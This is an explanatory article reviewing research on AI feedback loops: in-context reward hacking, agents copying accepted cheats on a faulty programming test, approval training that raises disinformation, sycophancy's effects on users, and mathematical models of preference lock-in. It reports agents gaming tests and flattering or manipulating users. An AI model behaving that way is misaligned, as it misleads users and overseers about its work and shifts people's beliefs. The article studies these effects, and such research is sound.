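Agents can use feedback when someone tells them to win approval. In a 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues gave a language model the goal of increasing engagement on Twitter. The model could see its earlier tweets and revise them. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even though the model's weights never changed. The models they used are now far out of date, but any agent on Moltbook could change its behaviour in response to feedback in the same way.

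In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) built a simulated forum in which likes and dislikes counted toward a score for some agents. Each agent saw its score from the previous round before planning its next actions, and some also got a tip from a "coach". The coached agents formed stable ties with one another. Since the researchers supplied the goal, this doesn't show that agents would pursue likes without it.

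Training a model to win over an audience, by contrast, changes its weights. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. GPT-4o judged whether the messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

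| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even though its posts also became more popular. The increases in misleading sales pitches, three or four in about a thousand, were small enough to be due to chance. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56 per cent of the time, so the gain in appeal carried over from the simulated audience.

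These results suggest that training for popularity can make a model less truthful, but doesn't always. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading while gaining hardly any customers, so something other than approval may have contributed. To find out how much of the change came from approval, researchers would also need to train the same models on randomly chosen messages.

### Copying an approved cheat

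Approval given to one agent can also change what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

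Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

The odds of an agent copying a cheat were about 22 times as high when the cheat was labelled accepted in the record as when it was labelled rejected, left unlabelled or marked as accepted but later reversed by an audit. But a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated.

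This looks like norm learning. Like the people who had seen an outraged feed, these agents copied others before anyone had judged their own work. Vaid makes a similar comparison with research on how people follow what others do. Consistent with this, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

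But agents may have copied the cheat because the record showed that it worked. Showing a lone agent a working, unattributed cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate made no difference. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Those agents had not seen anyone cheat, so norm learning cannot explain their cheating.

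On Moltbook, by contrast, Li and colleagues found no sign that agents learned from the posts they commented on. They compared an agent's 20 posts before a comment with its next 20, and the later posts had moved no closer in meaning to the post it commented on than to random posts from the same day. The tasks may explain the difference. Vaid's agents had to submit code and could learn from the record how to get it accepted, whereas an upvote on Moltbook doesn't help an agent complete its checklist.

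Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates could also reduce copying, depending on when they were posted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

Vaid also tested whether the cheating would continue when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. The weights did not change, so the habit seems to have depended mainly on the conversation, and little of it passed through the notes.

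## Does a flattering model change its users?

A flattering model can make its users more confident, at least for a short time, and they often say they want to use it again. The experiments so far don't show a lasting change in how users rate answers, so it is still a conjecture that months of praise would lead Omar to give a thumbs-down to the candid answers he once welcomed.

### Different ratings, same taste

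Suppose that for six months, Omar's chatbot praises his plans. He might use it more often or become surer that his budget is sound. He might also come to enjoy praise more, or to mind criticism more, so that he would rate the same two answers differently from before. Any of these changes could affect the ratings that the developer collects, but only the last is a change in taste.

People who use a chatbot more supply more of its ratings. Suppose 100 users prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 80 per cent of the time, and another 100 prefer it 40 per cent of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the flattering answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons. If half of the second group then stop using the chatbot because they find it cloying, the flattering answer wins 67 per cent. Nobody's taste has changed, but a developer who trains on the new ratings will get a more flattering model.

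Certainty can also affect ratings. If Omar is now convinced that his budget has no gap, he may give a thumbs-down to an answer that points one out, because he thinks the answer is wrong. He may still want accurate answers as much as ever. Having him rate answers about somebody else's budget would be one way to check.

### Being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how certain users felt and how much they wanted to use the model again. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time.

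The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated differences, in points on seven-point scales, between people who got flattering replies and those who got critical ones.

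| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

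Discussing their own conflicts with the flattering model made people about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, and about 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again. They also trusted it more. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

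Neither a reply's tone nor its being labeled as AI-written significantly affected how far it swayed people, although they trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. So knowing that the flattery came from a machine did little to protect them.

The main weakness is that the study compared flattering replies with critical ones, which told people that they were in the wrong. The difference in certainty could mean that flattery made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they had found that readers often took neutral replies as mild endorsement.

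Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, removed this problem by editing validating language out of a model's replies to make a neutral version. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral model did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Neither measure is the same as feeling in the right, but the results suggest that criticism may account for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

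### How much flattery do people want?

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering model got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than people who chose the other models to say it gave the most useful advice.

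Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead found that people slightly preferred the less flattering chatbot. They had 1,510 people make decisions, some after a chat with an ordinary chatbot and some after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their first inclination. People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this last difference could easily be due to chance.

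The two results are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already flattering. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported what the user was inclined to do, compared with 77 per cent for the more flattering version. People may prefer some flattery to none without wanting more than they already get. If so, users' approval gives developers a reason to keep models flattering, but not to make them more flattering.

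All of these are either answers to questions about future use or choices with almost nothing at stake. None of the three studies followed people afterwards to see whether they returned to a flattering model in their own time.

### Surer, but not always more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control. The researchers told the model to affirm the views of one group and challenge those of another, and gave it no special instructions for a third. A control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

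Brief conversations with a flattering model made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Models that challenged people's views had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking with a flattering model. They saw the flattering models as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, the researchers separated facts from validation. Some models supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only affirmed or disagreed. One-sided facts mostly explained the change in people's attitudes, while validation mostly explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. A developer who made a model less gushing but didn't change which facts it selected might therefore lower its ratings without reducing its influence on users' attitudes.

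One-sided answers can make even a careful person too sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says yes whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Suppose Omar is 60 per cent sure that his budget is sound. He believes that the model approves 80 per cent of sound budgets and 40 per cent of unsound ones, so its approval should double his odds, from 1.5 to 3, and make him 75 per cent sure. If the model in fact approves 80 per cent of both kinds, its approval is no evidence that his budget is sound, and he should have stayed at 60 per cent. He became too sure because he underestimated how often the model approves unsound budgets, even though he reasoned correctly from that estimate.

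Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice can still lead people away from their first inclination. Each participant was given ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either chatted with a model for about three minutes or decided without one.

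The researchers measured the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, because both groups moved toward the middle. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat, so the extra flattery weakened the moderating effect of the advice but didn't make decisions more extreme. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

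People nevertheless became surer that they had chosen well. With the ordinary chatbot, certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People also became more accurate on those tasks, so some of the increase was justified. The more flattering chatbot raised certainty further but seemed to improve accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always significant.

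The subject matter may explain why Rathje and colleagues found more extreme attitudes and Conlon and Schwardmann did not. Someone deciding how to invest three dollars has less to defend than someone arguing about abortion. The models' instructions also matter. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes only from models told to be flattering or challenging, not from standard models. Neither study therefore shows that the models people ordinarily use make their attitudes more extreme, though both found that extra flattery has an effect in that direction.

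### Small biases that grow

People may also pick up a bias from a system that has learned it from other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 participants whether the faces in groups of 12, each group shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on these answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time.

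The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a picture gives few clues to how someone will label it, the best guess is always the more common label. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, of which 53 per cent were "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every picture. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Preference-based fine-tuning can also turn a small bias in people's judgements into a large one, but through a different mechanism.

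Next, 50 new participants judged the faces and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Once they began seeing them, this rose to 56.3 per cent on average, and to 61 per cent by the last block of trials. Since they answered first each time, they were not simply copying the network. Another group saw other people's answers instead, and that group's own answers did not change significantly.

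The same process can improve people's judgement. In one experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms influenced participants about equally, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

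These experiments had good controls, and they are evidence that people can bias a machine and that the machine can then bias other people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had biased, so they did not test whether the bias would pass back into a machine. Their systems also did not praise anyone or learn from ratings. The network pushed everyone toward "more sad", whereas a flattering model agrees with each user and so pushes people who disagree with one another in opposite directions. If flattery does strengthen people's views, individual opinions might move apart while the average stays the same.

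### Three weeks of flattery

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer one, randomly assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those given a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

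People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The flattering group were also a little less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others.

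The researchers did not find several of the effects they looked for. People in the flattering group had about the same intellectual humility as those in the neutral group and felt about as well understood by other people. They were no more certain of their views after the conversations, and they did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found inflated self-ratings after one conversation. That effect may fade, or it may depend on the subject or on how researchers measure it.

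The lower satisfaction could mean that flattery raises the standard by which people judge others. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to think of someone they would normally go to for advice. Compared with participants who had talked with a neutral model, those who had had one conversation with a flattering model expected that making themselves understood to that person would take more effort. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. If people come to judge friends by what a flattering model offers, they might also judge a model's candid answers more harshly, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that.

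Participants did rate the models after each conversation. The flattering model got higher helpfulness ratings than the neutral one, but its helpfulness ratings did not rise over the three weeks. Only the rating of how well people felt the model understood them increased, and it increased faster for the flattering model. A growing taste for flattery would probably have raised the other ratings too. This is a weak test, though, because each person rated only one model and had nothing to compare it with.

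### Liking it less and wanting it more

The closest thing to evidence that ratings change with exposure is a study of warmth, not flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. They made the model friendlier or more distant by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, at five strengths. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship.

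After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found friendly versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen by about 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and risen by about 0.19 for the distant ones. Friendly and distant versions got similar ratings for helpfulness throughout.

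If flattery works the same way, people's approval of it should weaken with use, whereas a self-reinforcing loop requires approval to strengthen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly use for training, overstate how much people will like a friendly model in the long run. People also liked a moderately friendly version best, rather than the friendliest one.

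But people who had spent the month with a friendly version rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. They also felt sadder when the conversations ended. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and a month later their model's friendliness had made no detectable difference to their interest in companionship.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking a thing less while wanting it more. Omar's thumbs-up probably reflects how much he liked an answer, while his continued use may depend more on what he wants. Warmth could therefore gradually lose its advantage if a developer trains on ratings, but might keep it if the developer trains on how often people come back.

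The falling ratings don't show that people's tastes changed. Each person rated only the version they had, and they may have grown bored with it without their tastes changing. A model can also be warm while telling people they are wrong, so a study of warmth is at best indirect evidence about sycophancy.

### Does a model's praise reinforce what it praises?

Awards given at random made some Reddit users write more posts like the one that had won. None of these studies of AI models tested whether people similarly repeat what a model has praised. They measured opinions, intentions and ratings, or single decisions after a conversation.

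There is some reason to doubt that flattery would have this effect. In the formula for Nora's reviews, likes change what she writes only if one kind of review gets more of them than another. If a model praises every plan that Omar shows it, bold or cautious, its praise gives him no reason to prefer one kind, though it does give him a reason to show his plans to the model instead of his accountant. Ibrahim and colleagues found a shift toward the model as a source of advice, which would fit this explanation, although they did not test whether praise caused it. A model that praised only bold plans could influence what he writes much more.

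A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether a chatbot's praise changes its users. Researchers could ask people to write a series of short business plans and have a chatbot praise only the bold plans for half of the participants and only the cautious ones for the rest. They would then stop the praise and see which kind each group kept writing. To check that participants weren't just treating the praise as advice, the researchers could tell them beforehand that it had nothing to do with quality.

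### How to detect a change in taste

To test whether flattery changes the preferences behind people's ratings, researchers could randomly assign people to use a flattering or a neutral model for several months. Before and after, all participants would need to choose between the same pairs of answers, one candid and one flattering, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The answers should be about other people's problems and come with the relevant facts. Otherwise, someone who had become surer about their own affairs could reject a candid answer as mistaken, which would look like a change in taste. People who stopped using their model may be the ones who dislike flattery most, so the researchers would also have to pay them to make the final choices.

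Suppose both groups choose the flattering answer half the time at the start. If the group using the flattering model choose it 58 per cent of the time at the end and the neutral group 51 per cent, flattery has increased the taste for flattery by about 7 percentage points. If the first group choose it only 44 per cent of the time, they have tired of it, and their ratings would push the next model back toward candour. Repeating the choices a few months later would show whether either change lasts.

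Companies are in the best position to run this experiment, since some already run A/B tests. They would mainly have to keep the groups of users separate for longer and ask everyone to judge the same pairs of answers.

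## What does the coupled loop predict?

If people come to like whatever a chatbot produces most, and its developer keeps retraining it on what they like, a style with a small lead can take over both the chatbot's output and its users' tastes. Training data from outside the loop can prevent this. These predictions come from a mathematical model, and nobody has tested them by following a real chatbot and its users through several rounds of retraining. They depend most on the assumption that users' tastes move toward the chatbot's output, which is also the assumption with the least evidence.

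### Picking, retraining and changing tastes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into rounds. In each round, a model produces several candidates and users pick one. The developer trains the next version to imitate the picks, sometimes mixed with a fixed collection of real examples, called reference data. Users' tastes then move a little toward the new version's average output.

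Every output x has a feature vector, φ(x), a list of numbers describing qualities such as tone or topic. Another vector, w, describes what users like. The reward r(x) is the dot product of the two, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Users pick each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(κr), where κ is their choice sharpness. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If users' tastes matched one style perfectly and had nothing in common with another, they would choose the first 73 per cent of the time with a κ of 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with a κ of 5.

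The first update equation gives the share of each output in the next version of the model:

new p(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x).

Here p(x) is the current share, p_ref(x) is the share in the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training data that consists of users' picks. H(x) is the factor by which picking raises or lowers an output's share. When users choose among very many candidates,

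H(x) = e^(κr(x)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(κr) over the model's current output. This has the same form as the best policy in preference-based fine-tuning, with κ in place of the optimisation strength. But each round starts from the latest model, so the effects accumulate.

The second equation updates users' tastes:

new w = (1 − ρ) × w + ρ × (average φ of the new model's output).

The preference adaptation rate, ρ, is how fast tastes follow the model. If ρ is 0.2, tastes move a fifth of the way toward the model's average output in each round.

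### From a small lead to lock-in

Suppose a chatbot gives either pleasing advice, with feature vector (1, 0), or candid advice, with feature vector (0, 1). At first, 60 per cent of its answers are pleasing and users prefer neither kind, so w is (0, 0). Let κ be 1 and ρ be 0.2, and assume there is no reference data and there are very many candidates.

In the first round, users pick without regard to style. Pleasing answers make up 60 per cent of their picks and 60 per cent of the next version's answers. Users of that version have now seen more pleasing answers than candid ones, and their tastes for the two move to 0.2 × (0.6, 0.4), or (0.12, 0.08). This gives pleasing answers a reward advantage of 0.04.

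In the second round, this advantage multiplies the odds of a pleasing answer by e^0.04, from 1.5 to 1.56, which raises the share of pleasing answers to 61.0 per cent. Tastes then move to about (0.218, 0.142). The advantage is now 0.076, which raises the share to 62.7 per cent in the third round. Each increase in the share strengthens the taste, which then increases the share again.

| Round | Pleasing answers | Reward advantage of pleasing answers | Pleasing answers if tastes stay fixed |
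|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 0.08 | 60% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 0.11 | 60% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 0.52 | 60% |
| 14 | 99.2% | 0.78 | 60% |

If tastes stay fixed, neither style has an advantage, and the share remains at 60 per cent. So in this example, only the coupling between tastes and training causes the lock-in. If 60 per cent of the answers had been candid at the start, candid answers would have taken over instead.

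The result doesn't require tastes to change quickly. If ρ were 0.02, a tenth as large, the share of pleasing answers would take about 27 rounds instead of 10 to reach 91 per cent. The share would also rise more slowly with only two candidates, reaching 60.5 per cent in the second round instead of 61.0, because users can't pick a pleasing answer when both candidates are candid.

Lock-in can also happen without any change in tastes if users start out with a preference. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an earlier study with fixed preferences, an image model produced more and more pictures of airplanes because its simulated users liked them best. Unlike a loop with fixed preferences, the coupled loop can also lock in a style that nobody preferred at first.

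Wei and colleagues prove two general results for training without reference data. The first is that picking leaves a model's output unchanged only if users equally like everything the model still produces. This can happen when the model produces only one kind of output, which could be any kind, and users' tastes have fully adapted to it.

The second result gives conditions under which a particular kind will win. If it starts with a large enough share, and tastes start close enough to it, its rivals' combined share shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. As they shrink, the average output moves closer to the winner, so tastes do too, and the winner keeps its advantage. In the two-style example, the theorem requires pleasing answers to start with more than 87.5 per cent of the output, and users to like them already. The example starts far from meeting either condition and still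 locks in, so the theorem covers only some cases of lock-in.

The winner also needs a feature vector that no rival shares. Users in the model cannot distinguish between answers with identical feature vectors, so their choices never favour one over the other. A chatbot could therefore end up giving only pleasing answers and still phrase its praise in many ways.

### How much outside data is enough?

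Reference data pulls the model back toward the same mix in every round. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it, the loop has only one resting point and reaches it from any start. The condition is

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2κ) × (2 + e^(2κ)) and L_w = 2κe^(4κ).

If two copies of the loop start with different models and different tastes, the constant L_p is an upper limit on how much users' picks can magnify the difference between the models, and L_w is an upper limit on how much the difference in tastes can add. Only a fraction η of the training data consists of picks, so if η is small enough, the two copies become more alike each round and converge to the same state.

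At a κ of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w is about 109. The sum in the condition is about 357, so η must be less than 1/357, or 0.28 per cent, which means at least 99.7 per cent of the training data must be reference data. If tastes stay fixed, the condition involves only L_p, and η must be less than 0.72 per cent. A model trained on so few picks will closely match its reference data whatever users like, so the guarantee mostly covers loops in which users have little influence on the model.

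The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we add reference data with 60 per cent pleasing and 40 per cent candid answers to the two-style example, and half of the training data consists of picks, the loop still has a single resting point, with 67 per cent pleasing answers. Direct calculation shows that there is only one resting point until picks make up about 79 per cent of the data, nearly 300 times the share that the theorem allows.

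Beyond that point, the outcome can depend on where the chatbot and its users start. With 80 per cent picks, the loop has two stable resting points, at about 28 and 86 per cent pleasing answers. The chatbot that starts at 60 per cent, with users who have no preference, ends at 86 per cent, while one that starts at 20 per cent, with users whose tastes are (0.2, 0.8), ends at 28 per cent.

A developer could therefore use far more of its users' picks than the theorem allows and still avoid lock-in, at least in this example. But a loop with a single resting point can still drift. When half the data comes from picks, the loop ends up 7 percentage points more pleasing than the reference data, because users have acquired a taste for pleasing answers.

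### Simulated users

No people took part in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Classifiers turned each picture or text into a feature vector, and the formula for users' choices made the selections.

The main experiment used an image generator and the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers briefly trained the generator on a set of that size. When the users began by preferring only airplanes and training used no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the users began by preferring cats instead, cats came to dominate the output. With 90 per cent reference data, all ten categories kept roughly equal shares with either starting preference.

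A second image generator showed the same pattern more slowly, with airplanes at about 59 per cent after 10 rounds. In the text experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote news items for simulated users who wanted sports. Sports made up more than 90 per cent of its output by the tenth round.

These experiments show that real generators can lock in when users' picks are the only training data. They hardly test the coupling, because the users already had a complete preference and their tastes changed by only 1 per cent per round, so fixed tastes would have led to much the same result. When the researchers made tastes change faster, lock-in slowed down, because users who had loved only airplanes came to like the other pictures they saw. Coupling creates a preference in users who have none, but at first it can weaken a preference that the model doesn't yet satisfy.

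The generators also changed much more slowly than the equations predict. With a κ of 5, the value in the main experiment, the equations predict that the share of airplanes rises from 10 to about 94 per cent in a single round. With a κ of 1, the share should pass 90 per cent within five rounds, but in the experiment the categories stayed close to balanced. One likely reason is that the equations assume a generator matches its training data exactly, which brief training doesn't achieve. GPT-2 did not produce equal shares of the four news topics even when trained on equal shares. The figure of 14 rounds in the two-style example is therefore not a forecast for any real chatbot.

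The success of the reference data doesn't test the theorem either. At a κ of 5, the theorem's condition allows about one pick in 10 billion training examples, but the experiment used one in ten. It still stabilised, which is further evidence that the condition is much stricter than necessary.

### Drift without changing tastes

A model could drift from one release to the next even if users' tastes never changed, so a developer who saw its chatbot grow more pleasing over several releases could not conclude that those tastes had changed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop between a language model and its reward model. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives high scores to confident answers. Training makes the language model more confident, and the developer then collects new ratings, mostly of confident answers,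 to retrain the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that these ratings can reinforce the mistake, particularly when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

Retraining a model on its own output is not usually enough to strengthen a tendency. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a superstitious optimism about luck, and then trained each new version on text from the one before. When the new versions simply imitated that text, the trait usually stayed at the same level or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents instead of chat. Growth could also depend on small differences in the first model's training. In one series, the optimism about luck grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded when it had learned from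 26.

Wei and colleagues' equations predict no growth in this case, because nobody was picking. If every candidate is equally likely to be picked, H(x) is 1 and the shares stay the same.

Roe and colleagues then used DPO to add a preference, with the latest version's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits now grew reliably when each round continued from the latest version, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. The researchers left sycophancy out of this part of the study and assumed that users always prefer the latest version.

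The growth also had drawbacks that the equations leave out. Sentences became much shorter by the fourth round, and some models became repetitive. Real users would probably stop liking a chatbot well before it reached that state.

### Beliefs and thinking skills

Tastes are not the only thing that could circulate between people and models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a loop of beliefs. Each user combines private evidence with the model's opinion, and the model learns its opinion from the users. Users treat the model as an independent source, so they count their own views twice, once directly and once when the model repeats them. The group becomes permanently confident in a false belief if

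number of users × model's trust in users × users' trust in the model > 1.

With 100 users, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1. The users in this model don't reward the chatbot for agreeing, so even a chatbot that didn't seek approval could help spread a mistake.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of a loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of topics in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. After each of three switches to a new model version, the trend in variety turned downward. This is the only evidence here from real use, and it is weak. When they followed individual heavy users, variety fell significantly on only two of six measures. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. People may also use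 a new version for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their views.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, propose a loop with three variables, which are human cognitive capacity (H), the quality of the data that people and models produce (Q), and the capability of models (M). They change over time as follows:

rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

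rate of change of Q = cH − dA + r_Q

rate of change of M = eQ − fS + r_M.

Here u is how much people rely on AI, from 0 to 1. A and S stand for the harm from AI-generated content and synthetic noise, and in the simulations both are proportional to u × M. The r terms represent outside help, such as education or careful selection of data, and the other letters are positive constants.

The equations in Wu and colleagues' model don't support their conclusion that the system switches from growth to decline above a critical level of reliance. M does not appear in the equation for H, so if u is fixed, more capable models have no effect on people and the loop is not closed. For any u above 0, H settles at (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(bu), and Q and M then settle too. As people rely more on AI, this level of H falls smoothly. The researchers placed their threshold where the simulated curve for Q changes most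 sharply, but a smooth curve can have such a point without any change in how the system behaves.

The equations could have a threshold if u rose with M, meaning that people relied more on AI models as those models improved. Wu and colleagues describe something like this in words but leave it out of the equations, which they call a conceptual model. Their model has no ratings or tastes, so it makes no prediction about approval drift. But it describes how people could become worse at checking a chatbot's answers even if their tastes never changed, a harm that the two-style example leaves out.

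### Whose approval should count?

In the two-style example, users' average reward rises from 0 to about 0.86 in 14 rounds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with their tastes. A developer who judged the chatbot by its ratings would see steady improvement. If candid answers had started ahead, the ratings would have risen just as much. The developer therefore cannot tell from approval which outcome is better once the chatbot can change what people approve of.

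*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general form of this problem. In one of its examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. A system that adds up Bob's reactions over three or more steps gets the highest total by converting him. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him such material, but afterward he would always want more.

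Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose tastes should count, and find a problem with each.

| Tastes by which to judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's tastes at each moment | The system can gain by changing them |
| The person's final tastes | Any influence is fine if the person ends up satisfied |
| The person's initial tastes | The system may hold people to tastes they would have outgrown |
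| The tastes the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people improve their tastes |
| Tastes at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Almost any action may break the rule |
| Current tastes, looking only one step ahead | Quick influence, such as clickbait, can still pay |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
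| Every set of tastes the person could have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

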